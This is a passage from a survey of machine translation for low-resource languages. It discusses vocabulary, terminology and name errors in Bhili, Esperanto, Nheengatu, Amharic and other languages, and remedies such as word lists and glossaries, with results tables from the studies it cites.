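Bhili has about 13 million speakers in western and central India. It shares much of its vocabulary with Gujarati but uses the same script as Hindi. Existing models and commercial translation services didn't cover it, so Singh, Bhardwaj and colleagues built a corpus of 110,000 sentences in Bhili, Hindi and English (*Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT*, 2025). A team of about ten professional translators spent 27,000 hours translating Hindi news, government documents and school textbooks into Bhili. A machine translation system produced the English sentences.

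The researchers fine-tuned ten models on 108,000 of these sentences, about ten times as many as in the Efik study. The 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 performed best in three of the four translation directions, and mT5-base was slightly ahead in the fourth, from Hindi into Bhili.

| Direction | NLLB-200 (600 million), chrF++ | mT5-base, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Bhili to Hindi | 60.6 | 58.7 |
| Bhili to English | 53.0 | 45.5 |
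| Hindi to Bhili | 42.3 | 42.8 |
| English to Bhili | 35.2 | 33.6 |

Native speakers of Bhili then reviewed 100 randomly chosen NLLB-200 translations from the four directions. They found that the model often put Gujarati words or unsuitable verb endings into its Bhili, particularly in administrative and news text. It also chose the wrong sense of words with several meanings, mostly when translating from English into Bhili. The reviewers also found inconsistent specialist vocabulary, and missing and invented content in all directions. Singh and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 sentences had each problem, so the review doesn't show which errors matter most.

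The printed examples show that it can be hard to decide which words are foreign. In one, the model kept the Hindi greeting *namaskar* where a Bhili speaker would say *johar*, a clear error. In another, which the researchers cite as Gujarati influence, the output ends in *chhe*, the Gujarati for "is", while the reference has *se*. But one of the Bhili source sentences in the test set also ends in *chhe*. The translators came from a district close to Gujarat, Rajasthan and Maharashtra, where dialects vary, so the model may have learned the form from its own training data.

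The scripts are further evidence of this. Gujarati is normally written in its own script, but the model wrote Gujarati words in the script used for Bhili and Hindi, so it can't simply have copied strings from the Gujarati text in its pretraining. It either transliterated the words or learned them from the Bhili corpus.

Formal vocabulary is even harder to classify. For the sentence "This format is not approved by any official body", the model wrote the English words "format" and "official body" in Bhili spelling. The reference translation uses *prarup* and *adhikarik nikay*, which are the usual Hindi terms. Both versions borrow from a larger language, and the model's mistake was to borrow from English where the translator borrowed from Hindi.

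Bapna and colleagues had found a more extreme version of the problem in Dogri, where much of the output was misspelled or ungrammatical Hindi. They blame the training data. Hindi is so much more common on the web that text collected as Dogri easily contains some of it, and the model learns the mixture. Hired translators wrote the Bhili corpus, so such contamination should be much rarer there, but they worked from Hindi sentences, which could have encouraged them to keep Hindi words.

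Several other Bhili errors look like the confusions in Google's study, even though this model had plenty of parallel data. "I have pain in my teeth" became "My teeth are not working". A cricketer's wish to give up the captaincy became a wish to share his talent. "We need to do exercise" became a question about doing "the math work". About a tenth of the training sentences came from textbooks, where an exercise is often a maths problem, so the model may have linked the Bhili word to the wrong kind of exercise.

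The subject of the training text also made a large difference to the scores. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a separate NLLB-200 model on government text alone. Translating from Bhili to Hindi, it scored 60.1 on other government text but 33.4 on textbooks.

### Compound words in Esperanto

Esperanto forms much of its vocabulary by regularly combining roots and affixes, so a translator can often work out a word's literal meaning from its parts. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, de Gibert and de Gibert (2026) tested the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 on the language without fine-tuning. The model covers Esperanto, which has a lot of parallel data, and it performed well. One human judge per direction compared its translations of 100 sentences between Spanish and Esperanto with those of two other systems, and preferred NLLB-200 about half the time.

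Most of its remaining errors involved compounds. It translated *flugaparatoj* ("flight devices") word for word as *aparatos de vuelo*, instead of using the normal Spanish word, *aviones* ("planes"). Likewise, it translated *neĝtabulo* ("snow board") as *tabla de nieve* ("board of snow"), although Spanish speakers say *snowboard*. In the same sentence, it correctly translated the name of the sport, *neĝtabulado*, as *snowboard*, so it evidently could produce the right word but still translated *neĝtabulo* part by part.

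These errors are milder than mT5-small's "morning" for the Efik "morning food", because NLLB-200 translated both parts of each Esperanto word and failed only to use the conventional Spanish name. A Spanish reader can still guess what a "board of snow" is. Literal translation is more misleading when readers can't work out the meaning from the parts, as with the Efik for "tomatoes".

Not all of the wrong words were compounds. When NLLB-200 translated a sentence about ocelots into Esperanto, it used *ofero*, a sacrifice or offering, for the animals' prey. Another system, a fine-tuned Llama model, translated the juice of a red beet (*beto*) as the juice of *betún*, Spanish for shoe polish. The second error looks like a confusion of similar spellings. The study had only one judge per translation direction and gave no error counts, so it can't show which types of error were more common.

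### Adding bilingual word lists

Jones and colleagues observe that anyone with a pocket dictionary could correct most of the animal errors. They therefore built on the Google study with an experiment in 208 languages, testing whether using bilingual word lists during training could help a model correct such errors.

They used two very different word lists. They took 66 million word pairs in 177 languages from PanLex, a public database compiled from about 2,500 dictionaries. They created the second list, GATITOS, themselves, with about 4,000 English entries and their translations into 26 very low-resource languages. Nearly all of its entries are single words, including common words, numbers, months and days of the week. It also includes the names of the languages, which a model needs to avoid mistakes such as calling English "Tsonga".

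There are two main ways to work the lists into ordinary training text:

- **Swapping words.** The researchers replace about 40 percent of the words in a sentence with dictionary translations in random languages, and the model has to restore the original. In one example, "Last Saturday, we drove out" begins with the French *Dernier* for "Last" and has the Italian *noi* for "we". The model can recover "we" only by learning what *noi* means.
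- **Adding hints.** They put a few word pairs, such as "we" and its French translation *nous*, in front of the sentence. They then hide parts of the whole text, sometimes including the hints, and the model fills the gaps.

They also tried treating each word pair as a very short translated sentence. The table shows how much each method raised chrF for translation from English on FLORES-200, a public test set of Wikipedia sentences. It covers only languages without parallel data, and the methods were applied to monolingual text.

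| Method | All languages without parallel data | Those with GATITOS entries |
|---|---|---|
| Score without word lists | 28.7 | 26.6 |
| Word pairs alone | +1.4 | +5.1 |
| Swapping words | +0.4 | +4.8 |
| Adding hints | +0.5 | +5.6 |
| Swapping words and word pairs | +1.5 | +7.0 |
| Adding hints and word pairs | +0.8 | +5.6 |

The simplest method did about as well as the two more elaborate ones. Jones and colleagues consider this possibly their most useful long-term finding. Someone who wants to improve a model for a small language can add a word list to the training data unchanged. Swapping words or adding hints in parallel data, by contrast, lowered the average score across all languages by more than a point.

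Gains were much larger for languages with GATITOS entries, and further tests suggest that the quality of those entries is the reason. Jones and colleagues estimated the value of each list by regression across the languages without parallel data. On FLORES-200, a thousand extra GATITOS entries were associated with a gain of about 0.20 chrF, and a thousand extra PanLex entries with 0.07. On Google's test set, the figures were 0.26 and less than 0.01. These estimates are rough, because the regression explains less than half of the variation between languages. But they are consistent with a more direct test, in which training with GATITOS alone raised the score by about 5 points for languages without parallel data.

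The difference mattered more in a larger model, with 1.6 billion parameters and ten times the parallel data. Across all languages without parallel data, the lists no longer improved the FLORES-200 score for translation from English. But languages with GATITOS entries still gained 2.2 points from word pairs, and 3.4 when the researchers also swapped words. A bigger model apparently learns more of the vocabulary without a list, so a noisy list adds little, while a reliable one still helps.

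### What the word lists fix and what they leave

Jones and colleagues used the hit rate to check whether the lists reduced the confusions themselves. They compared the 1.6-billion-parameter model without lists with the version that had word pairs and swapped words. The table gives hit rates in percent for four groups of English words.

| Words | FLORES-200, without lists | With lists | Google's test set, without lists | With lists |
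|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in GATITOS | 36.6 | 45.5 | 33.4 | 44.9 |
| Animals not in GATITOS | 36.6 | 40.7 | 25.8 | 32.5 |
| Colours | 55.4 | 66.5 | 35.4 | 47.8 |
| Numbers | 63.3 | 66.8 | 53.5 | 58.0 |

Translations of colours and of the animal names in GATITOS improved by 9 to 12 points, two to three times as much as numbers, which the researchers included as a rough control because models confuse them less often. The lists therefore help with the words they were meant to help with, but they hardly change the overall scores. For translation into English on FLORES-200, the same model gained only 0.4 chrF on the GATITOS languages without parallel data.

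Translations of animal names missing from GATITOS, such as "otter" and "leopard", also improved by 4 to 7 points. Learning some animal names with certainty could help a model translate the others, because fewer candidates remain for each word. But this model also trained on PanLex, whose millions of entries probably include many of the missing names, which weakens the evidence for this effect.

Even with the lists, the model missed more than half of the animal names in GATITOS. Jones and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model leaving words out, inventing content or copying the source, faults that a dictionary doesn't address. The results for numbers support their explanation, because the model missed a third of the tested numbers on FLORES-200 even though numbers are comparatively easy and the lists contain all the tested ones.

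Word lists improved a translation from Mizo, a language of northeastern India, but left serious errors. In the reference translation, the world has over 5,000 languages, more than twenty of them with at least 50 million speakers. Without word lists, the model's output mentioned 5,000 houses in a city and repeated the phrase three times. With them, the output was that there are 5,000 languages in the world, "20 of which are 50 million languages". The vocabulary is mostly right in the second version, but the speakers are missing and the second half makes no sense.

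Word lists can also teach a model the wrong sense of a word. The researchers replaced words without checking which meaning applied, so the English verb "to fool" could become *sot*, a French noun for a foolish person, instead of *tromper*. They accepted such errors, which they thought might even train the model to use context, but they didn't test the effect on words with several senses.

The benefit varies widely between languages. With GATITOS alone, translation from English on Google's test set improved by 11 points for Goan Konkani and 9 for Mizo, but worsened by a point for Maithili. Fulfulde, which had the steepest fall in hit rate in the earlier study, gained nothing. The two results are for opposite directions of translation, but they suggest that a language with a serious vocabulary problem isn't necessarily among those a word list helps most.

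Translated sentences are still a stronger remedy than word lists. For ten languages with GATITOS entries, Jones and colleagues compared the lists with trusted parallel text, again for translation from English. The average FLORES-200 score was 21.1 with neither, 24.4 with word lists, 33.6 with parallel text and 34.2 with both. But the parallel text contained about 23 times as many words as the lists and is much more expensive to produce. A list of 4,000 words is worth buying for a language with almost no translated text, and becomes less valuable as the number of translated sentences grows.

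The researchers also tried supplying dictionary hints during translation, so that users could correct a model's vocabulary without retraining it. But the translations got worse as more hints were added, and the output often contained long runs of the special markers that separate hints from text. The researchers suspected the method needed only small changes to work and expected it to suit large general language models better.

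## Distorted technical and domain terms

A domain term is a word or phrase with a fixed meaning in a field such as medicine or law. The word lists that improved a model's translation of animal and colour words help little with domain terms, because nearly all their entries are common single words. Domain terms also need more precise translation. If a translated patient leaflet has "eye infusion" where the original has "eye ointment", the related word is no better than an unrelated one, and it may be worse because it looks plausible.

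### Why terms are harder than other words

The text available for fine-tuning usually covers a different subject from the text to be translated. In *From Priest to Doctor*, Marashian, Rice and colleagues (2024) simulated the common case in which the only parallel text is the Bible. They fine-tuned mBART on Bible verses, then had it translate medical text from English into Maltese, Polish, Croatian and Icelandic, none of which had been in its pretraining. One English sentence was an instruction to use the other eye medicine last if it is an ointment. The Maltese output refers instead to "the other woman" (*il-mara*). In Google Translate's English version of that output, she is punished in the end, though Google Translate may have introduced the punishment itself.

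Tokenizers also tend to split rare terms into pieces, and the decoder has to get every piece right. If a term has six pieces and each has a 90 percent chance of being correct, the chance that the whole term is correct is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which tests general language models on the Greek physician Galen, supports the link between rarity and failure. Of 57 failures, 20 involved mineral compounds and 15 plant names, while common terms such as *krasis* ("mixture") caused no consistent trouble.

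A model may also have learned a word, but in the wrong sense. In Tshivenda, a South African language, a register is *ridzhisitara* in mathematics and *redzhistara* in an election. *Mitigating Language Barriers in Education* (2025), a study of Czech school texts translated into Ukrainian, attributes some errors to training data that contained the correct translation only in other contexts. Something similar may have happened when mT5-small translated the Efik phrase for "oil of the earth" as "mining companies".

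Finally, the target language may have no settled term. In *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned NLLB-200 for Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. Their 13,025 Portuguese-Nheengatu training pairs include much of Brazil's constitution, which fifteen Indigenous translators had translated. On articles held out from training, the model usually kept the grammar and the legal citations but mistranslated terms such as "civil registry" and "death certificate".

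Rarity doesn't fully explain those errors. The researchers counted 90 missed terms from 60 glossary entries, only eight of which appeared two or fewer times in the training data. The median was ten occurrences. Several entries had competing translations in the written sources, and the largest modern dictionary had a usable match for just one of 54 outstanding legal terms. Increasing the model from 600 million to 1.3 billion parameters didn't improve legal translation into Nheengatu either. This makes sense if the terms lack an agreed translation, since a larger model would have no more evidence of one.

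### What a term turns into

The first two of the table's five outcomes come from *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), which tested Google's Gemini on Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Professional translators produced the Hausa examples for *AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | English term | Rendering | Produced by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sense | diabetes | "sugar" | Gemini, Dinka to English |
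| Literal translation of the parts | osteonecrosis | "bone of death" | Gemini, Dinka to English |
| Neighbouring term | ointment | *infużjoni* ("infusion") | mBART with a dictionary, English to Maltese |
| Loanword | protein | *furotin* | Human translator, English to Hausa |
| English word left in place | spectrogram | *spectrogram* | Human translator, English to Hausa |

Whether the last two outcomes are errors depends on what words the target language already has. A Hausa scientist may well say *furotin*, and "spectrogram" may have no Hausa equivalent. But another version of mBART left "ointment" in its Maltese output, although Maltese has a word for it, *ingwent*.

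### Science in six African languages

AfriScience-MT is the largest recent test of technical translation for low-resource languages among those discussed here. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yoruba and isiZulu. Abdulmumin and colleagues chose 230 open-access papers from 11 fields, with health by far the most common. They planned to translate the papers in full, but translators reported that scientific text took up to ten times as long as general text. Science communicators therefore wrote a plain-language summary of 250 to 350 words for each paper. Professional translators then translated the summaries, abstracts and lists of terms, creating new terms where none existed. The dataset has 7,605 English sentences translated into all six languages, and glossaries ranging from 130 entries (Hausa) to 587 (Yoruba).

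The researchers fine-tuned models on 5,792 of the sentences and tested them on 970, keeping all sentences from the same paper in the same set. The scores below are averages over translation into and out of English. They come from a version of COMET tuned on human ratings of African-language translations.

| Model | Preparation | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion | None | 65.9 |
| NLLB-200, 600 million | Fine-tuned | 66.7 |
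| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion | Fine-tuned | 67.3 |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | Fine-tuned | 62.6 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Fine-tuned | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | Ten examples and glossary terms | 65.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Ten examples and glossary terms | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Ten examples and glossary terms | 68.3 |

Fine-tuned NLLB-200 scores within a point of GPT-5.4 on single sentences. But NLLB-200 was already good at these languages before fine-tuning, which added only 1.4 points to the larger version's score. The result therefore doesn't apply to a language like Efik or Nheengatu, which NLLB-200 has to learn from scratch.

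Fine-tuning a model on good text from the wrong field can make it worse at technical translation. When Abdulmumin and colleagues fine-tuned the larger NLLB-200 on African news, its score for translation into Hausa fell from 61.9 to 55.7, and its chrF fell from 59.4 to 54.5. Fine-tuning on science instead raised the first score to 62.8. News training didn't lower results in every language, as chrF for isiZulu rose slightly.

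It is less clear whether adding the news data to the science data helps. Abdulmumin and colleagues report that it doesn't, and the COMET score for translation into Hausa fell from 62.8 to 56.7. But chrF rose by about a point for both Hausa and isiZulu.

### What kinds of errors the judges found

Abdulmumin and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, list the accuracy errors in translations of whole documents. No human experts rated the output. The judges compared each translation with the human reference and sorted the errors into types:

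- wrong translation, 77 to 80 percent;
- omission, 13 to 17 percent;
- addition, meaning content absent from the reference, 5 to 7 percent.

This breakdown covers only four closed models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and two generations of Gemini. It can't show whether fine-tuned NLLB-200 makes the same mix of errors, so it isn't evidence that NLLB-200 rarely invents content.

When translating from English, the two newer models averaged about 1.5 errors per document, compared with 3.1 to 3.4 for the older two. When translating into English, GPT's average fell from 3.9 to 2.3, but Gemini's fell only from 3.1 to 2.9.

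The error counts are not very reliable. GPT-5.5 found an average of 0.7 accuracy errors per document and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found 4.7, and the correlation between their counts was only 0.12. Gemini was also judging its own translations as well as others. But both judges found a large improvement in translation out of English, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size. The average fell from 0.47 errors to 0.02 according to GPT-5.5, and from 6.02 to 2.95 according to Gemini.

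Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that these translations fail mainly on terminology. That is plausible for scientific text, but the judges had no separate category for terms. They counted a wrong verb or a wrong number as a wrong translation, just like a wrong enzyme name, so the 77 to 80 percent is an upper limit on the share of term errors.

### Supplying the right terms

A glossary can supply terms that a model can't learn from its training data. *Leveraging Domain Knowledge at Inference Time for LLM Translation* (2025) distinguishes between using a glossary as helpful information and using it as a set of constraints that the translation must satisfy.

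Carraro and colleagues tried both methods on the Nheengatu constitution, with a glossary of 904 entries. They offered the terms as information by inserting the Nheengatu equivalent, between two markers, after a Portuguese term in the source sentence. They did this for 30 percent of the matching terms during training so that the model learned what the markers were for. They also added the glossary entries to the training data as word pairs, as Jones and colleagues did with their lists.

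The researchers measured success as the share of known source terms whose translation appears in the output. Without a glossary, the 600-million-parameter model produced 51.5 percent of the terms. Training with both methods raised this to 54.5 percent, and also supplying the terms during translation raised it to 66.2 percent. On the final test set, with a larger model, supplying the terms raised the share from 47.8 to 57.3 percent, although chrF++ fell by 0.6. In everyday conversation, the inserted terms did more harm than good, so the researchers recommend them only for specialised text.

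Constrained decoding is stricter because it requires the translation to include specified terms, whether or not the model would otherwise have produced them. In another comparison on the constitution, this method produced far more of the required terms but also made some translations repeat endlessly.

| Method | Terms produced | chrF++ | Repetitive output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms inserted in the source | 62.6% | 30.2 | Under 2% |
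| Terms forced during decoding | 83.3% | 29.4 | 8.2% |
| Forced, with repetitive output translated again freely | 77.3% | 30.0 | 0.9% |

The damage occurs in sentences that receive a forced term, where repetition rose from 3.6 to 16.4 percent and the longest output was nearly 18 times the length of its reference. The repair in the last row looks like a reasonable compromise because it keeps most of the extra terms and removes nearly all the loops, but no speakers of Nheengatu have yet judged the results. The glossary also doesn't cover every word missing from the training data. Nearly 9 percent of the content words in the legal test set appear in neither.

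General language models can use glossary entries supplied in a prompt, without retraining. In *TULUN*, Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) built a system that translates teaching material into Tetun for a health organisation in Timor-Leste. A translation model writes a draft, then Gemini 2.0 Flash revises it using matching glossary entries and the most similar past translations. When the same system was used for Bislama, the national language of Vanuatu, one draft mistranslated "potable", and Gemini replaced the error with *stret blong dring*, taken from an earlier translation.

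On 451 Tetun medical sentences, the draft scored 35.8 chrF++ and the revised version 47.9. Much of this gain comes from using a stronger model, since Gemini alone scored 44.6 when given ten example translations. The full system scored about three points higher, and Merx and colleagues don't report how much of that difference on this medical text comes from the glossary.

Marivate, Dzingirai and colleagues (2025) tested glossaries more directly in *Mafoko*, on translation from English into Tshivenda. Retrieving terms and definitions raised GPT-4o-mini's chrF++ from 17.7 to 39.4 in mathematics and from 27.0 to 36.9 in election text. But each field had only 20 test sentences, and some were hardly longer than a term, such as "The difference between numbers". A glossary can supply a large part of a sentence that short.

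In AfriScience-MT, by contrast, adding glossary terms to a prompt that already contained ten example translations changed the average COMET score of the four closed models by no more than 0.2 points. The glossaries may have provided little new information. In one Hausa prompt printed in the paper, the four entries are "covid", "covid-19", "infection" and "syndrome", and the first two are the same in both languages. COMET could also miss an improvement that affects one word in a long sentence.

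### Fitting a term into the grammar

A glossary normally lists one form of a word, but the sentence may need another. In their most successful method, Marashian and colleagues replaced each English word in medical text with its dictionary translation, kept the English word order, and trained mBART on the result. Average chrF on medical text rose from 18.3 to 42.5, but the Maltese output reads like a word-by-word substitution. It has *il oħra* for *l-oħra* ("the other") and the masculine *huwa* where the feminine *hija* is correct. "Eye medicine" became *għajn mediċina*, in English order, instead of *il-mediċina tal-għajnejn*.

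Inserted terms caused fewer problems in Nheengatu, which has simpler word forms. Carraro and colleagues examined every case in which an inserted term changed whether the model produced the expected translation. In 24 of the 26 gains, the term fitted the syntax of the sentence. The failures included nouns where a verb was needed, and a phrase that translates literally as "10 days two hands", in which the model wrote the number twice because "two hands" is the Nheengatu numeral for ten.

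A glossary can also lead a model to change words that were already right. Merx and colleagues had Gemini revise NLLB-200's translations into Rundi, the language of Burundi. The score fell by 1.3 chrF++ points when Gemini used a glossary and rose by 0.25 when it didn't. They traced the loss to incorrect substitutions Gemini made based on glossary entries.

### When there is no agreed term

All these methods depend on someone knowing the right term. *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of language models in medicine, found that clinicians disagree on whether to translate terms at all. The Japanese clinician generally wanted them in Japanese. The Thai clinician often preferred English, because many terms have no authoritative Thai form and a long drug name spelled out in Thai letters can be harder to recognise. *HealMed* therefore recommends judging whether a term is accurate separately from whether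 it follows local usage. Each language was represented by only one clinician, so these examples don't show how common each preference is.

Official sources can also differ. Marivate and colleagues combined term lists from South African government departments and universities, and kept every translation when the lists had several for one term. Nheengatu spelling is also unsettled, with at least four written traditions in use. In the constitution alone, the word for "states" appears as *istadu-ita* 63 times and *istadu-itá* 23 times. Carraro and colleagues describe their own glossary as provisional because they contacted the Nheengatu language academy and received no reply.

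Reference translations can also be wrong. Carraro and colleagues found that in at least three of 20 legal passages, the model was more faithful to the Portuguese than the published translation was. For example, the model wrote "sixty" where the published translation has 65. A Hausa training sentence in AfriScience-MT has a similar error. The English mentions 36 "non-synonymous mutations", changes in a gene that alter the protein it produces, but the Hausa literally means "36 changes that are not known". A model trained on this sentence learns the wrong meaning, and a score based on such a reference would penalize a model that translated the term correctly.

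The AfriScience-MT translators invented terms where Hausa or Luganda had none, and a model that has never seen an invented term is unlikely to produce it. If the model instead uses a loanword that scientists would understand, the mismatch still lowers its chrF score.

*TermJudge* (2026) evaluates English-to-French translation by having a language model judge from context whether a term's translation is valid in its field, rather than checking whether it matches a reference. The judge labels invalid translations by type of error, such as a neighbouring term, a general word or an invented literal translation. French has well-documented terminology for such a judge to draw on. For a language like Nheengatu, the judge would lack documented terminology just as the translation model does, so speakers who work in the field would have to decide.

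## Mistranslated, replaced and missing names

Translation models often get names wrong, even though speakers of a language usually know how to write them. This differs from terms such as "death certificate", for which a language may have no agreed word. Fine-tuned mT5-small turned William Otu into "William group", and other models have replaced an Ethiopian region with an Indian state and a prime minister with a terrorist organisation.

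Researchers call such names named entities, a category that also covers organisations, products, books and films. A wrong name can do more damage than most wrong words, because a similar name usually belongs to someone or something else. It can also make a search fail. *Amharic-English Cross-Language Question Answering Using Statistical Machine Translation* (2026) points out that if a system gets a name wrong when translating an Amharic question into English, it may never find the document with the answer.

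### Four ways to translate a name

A translator first has to notice that a word is a name, and then choose what to do with it.

| Treatment | Name in the source | Correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy it | Jogen Kalita (English) | Jogen Kalita (Mizo) |
| Transliterate it, by sound | ወንድምኩን (Amharic) | Wendimkun (English) |
| Translate its words | የኢትዮጵያ ዜና አገልግሎት (Amharic) | Ethiopian News Agency (English) |
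| Use the established form | *The Catcher in the Rye* (English) | *Il Giovane Holden*, "Young Holden" (Italian) |

mT5 and NLLB-200 have no separate component for any of this. They write a name token by token, like the rest of the sentence, and whichever treatment makes the next token most likely wins. The result can vary from one sentence to the next. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (2024) reports that NLLB-200, given "Sara is asleep" to translate into Persian, may put the whole sentence into Persian or leave "Sara" as it is. With a bare name and no sentence around it, the model tends to add invented content.

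Subword tokens make names harder to recognise. A rare name reaches the encoder in pieces, some of which also occur in ordinary words. If a piece appeared mostly in ordinary words during training, the model has learned to translate it. This is probably how Mr Wendimkun became "Mr. Brotherkun" in English. *Wendim* is Amharic for "brother", so the model translated that part and transliterated the rest.

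The decoder can also turn a name into a more common one that starts with similar sounds. NLLB-200 translated Gojam, an Ethiopian region, as "Gujarat", the Indian state. The decoder may have started with "Guj", which sounds close to the original name. Those letters nearly always continue as "Gujarat" in English text, so it would complete the name that way unless the source strongly favoured something else. Nobody has published how the model split either Ethiopian name, so both explanations are inferences from the output.

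### NLLB-200 and M2M-100 on Amharic

The two Ethiopian examples come from *Error Analysis of Multilingual Language Models in Machine Translation* (Alemyehu, Zahera and Ngonga Ngomo, November 2024), which tested translation between English and Amharic. It used four versions of NLLB-200 and two of M2M-100, both of which cover Amharic, without fine-tuning them. The test data came from the developers of Lesan, a translation system for low-resource languages, who had released 987 Amharic and 1,915 English sentences from news, Wikipedia, Twitter and conversation.

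After a 45-minute briefing, three third-year students at Addis Ababa University marked errors in the output under the MQM scheme and rated each translation from 0 (unrelated to the source) to 5 (almost perfect). The researchers left M2M-100 out of this stage because a first look showed that many of its translations were unrelated to the source. The table gives the ratings as percentages.

| Model | BLEU into English | BLEU into Amharic | Rating into English | Rating into Amharic |
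|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, 3.3 billion | 26.7 | 22.0 | 63.6% | 76.1% |
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion | 21.0 | 23.0 | 28.7% | 42.7% |
| NLLB-200, 1.3 billion, distilled | 15.4 | 21.5 | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| NLLB-200, 600 million, distilled | 12.8 | 20.9 | 37.5% | 38.6% |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion | 13.0 | 16.5 | – | – |
| M2M-100, 418 million | 3.1 | 11.9 | – | – |

The students often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.19 and 0.40 for seven of the eight combinations of model and direction, and 0.6 for the eighth. The ranking of the smaller models is therefore uncertain. For example, the students rated the largest NLLB-200 model far above the 1.3-billion-parameter version for translation into Amharic, although the smaller model has a slightly higher BLEU score.

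Mistranslation was the most common type of error, and Alemyehu and colleagues identify misread personal and place names as its main cause. Names were also often missing from the output or left untranslated. The researchers report no separate count of name errors, so the size of the problem is unknown. The test set of Ethiopian news and tweets is full of local names, so it presumably produced more of these errors than a set of recipes would have.

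Their examples fall into four groups.

| What happened | Name | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Name read as ordinary words | Mr Wendimkun | "Mr. Brotherkun" |
| | Sela Dingay, a town | "Salad Stone" |
| | The Walias, Ethiopia's football team | "guards" |
| Something better known took its place | Gojam | "Gujarat" |
| | Dr Abiy, the prime minister | "Al-Qaeda" |
| | Sela Dingay, in another translation | "Saturday" |
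| | Heineken | "crack cocaine" |
| Right treatment, wrong spelling | Coca-Cola | "KOKO KOLLA" |
| Literal translation (into Amharic) | *The Sound of Music* | "the sound of the music" |
| | Friendly, a company | a word for friendship |

"Salad Stone" combines two of these errors. *Dingay* means "stone", which the model translated, while "Salad" is an English word that merely resembles *Sela*.

All the models got Abiy's name wrong when translating into English, and the larger M2M-100 translated it as "Al-Qaeda". Spelling probably doesn't explain this error, since the names share little beyond their first letter. But both appear in news about politics and armed conflict, so the model may have confused words that appear in similar contexts, as with the translation of lions as hyenas. Gojam and Gujarat are both regions, and their names are also spelled similarly.

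The models translated "Russia", "Africa" and "Pakistan" correctly. These names occur so often in parallel data that a model can learn each one and its translation as a fixed pair, as it does with common nouns, without having to derive the spelling. Translating them correctly is therefore not evidence that a model can handle names in general.

Machine translation has some of the same weaknesses with Tigrinya, a related language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In *TIGQA* (2024), an attempt to build a question-answering dataset by machine translation, the words left untranslated were usually abbreviations or names, such as those of political parties and currencies.

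### Why names came out worse in English

Alemyehu and colleagues found that the models handled names better when translating from English into Amharic than from Amharic into English, even though translating into a low-resource language is usually harder than translating out of it. The researchers don't explain why.

One difficulty with Amharic names is that the Ethiopic script has no capital letters to mark them. In English, the capital letter in "Friendly" in the middle of a sentence gives the encoder a hint that the word is a name. Many Ethiopian names are also ordinary words, and nothing in the Amharic spelling distinguishes a man called Wendimkun from a phrase about brothers.

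English spelling also makes names difficult. A model writing an English name in Amharic needs roughly the right sounds, but to write an Amharic name in English it must also choose among several spellings of the same sound. In *Bootstrapping Transliteration with Constrained Discovery for Low-Resource Languages*, Upadhyay, Kodner and Roth (2018) note that no rule predicts the silent "e" in Bangalore or the "ee" in Lakshadweep. Spelling probably matters less in the Amharic study, where human judges could accept a reasonable variant.

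The comparison between translation directions may also be uneven. Lesan supplies different numbers of Amharic and English sentences, which suggests that the two directions used different texts. The printed errors into English mostly involve Ethiopian people, places and teams, while those into Amharic involve an American film and a company with an English name. A model trained largely on web text has far more American and English names than Ethiopian ones in its training data.

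Models seem to have more difficulty recognising the names than spelling them. Upadhyay and colleagues trained models only to transliterate words already known to be names, and in each of four Indian languages the models did better on local names than on foreign ones. In Tamil, accuracy was 24.3 percent for local names and 5.2 percent for foreign ones. Ethiopian names in Ethiopic script should likewise be among the easier names to spell, once a model has recognised them as names.

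### "Mr Shithole"

In January 2020, during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Myanmar, Facebook's automatic translation from Burmese to English rendered his name as "Mr Shithole". The error appeared on the official page of Aung San Suu Kyi, then Myanmar's leader, in a post about her meeting with Xi. According to the Reuters report in DispatchLIVE, *Facebook says technical error caused vulgar translation of Chinese leader* (2020), a headline in the Irrawaddy, a local news journal, became "Dinner honours president shithole".

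Facebook apologised and blamed a technical issue. The company said its system did not have Xi's name in its Burmese database and had guessed at the translation. When the company tested similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" and "shi", they gave the same result.

Those tests suggest that the opening syllable was enough to trigger the vulgar word. "Database" could mean a list of names or the training data, but either way the system had no fallback that copied or transliterated an unknown name. Google's translation tool did not make the same mistake, so the Burmese spelling alone can't have caused it. Facebook also temporarily switched off translation from Burmese to English, according to Global Voices' *Facebook apologizes for translating Chinese leader Xi Jinping's name as Mr Shithole* (2020).

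### Copying names into Mizo

Names are much easier to handle when both languages use the same alphabet and the names should be copied unchanged. Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation*, fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 on 11,522 sentence pairs from Indian court judgments. NLLB-200 already covered Mizo, which has about 830,000 speakers and uses the Latin alphabet. The researchers then checked 842 names, case numbers and dates that the human translator had copied unchanged.

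| Result | Names | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copied exactly | 814 | 96.7% |
| Altered | 15 | 1.8% |
| Left out | 13 | 1.5% |

The changes are small but could matter in court. The model turned "District Councils" into "District Council", which could refer to a different body. It also changed "Criminal Procedure Code, 1973" to "Code of Criminal Procedure, 1973", which is the official title but not the one the judge used.

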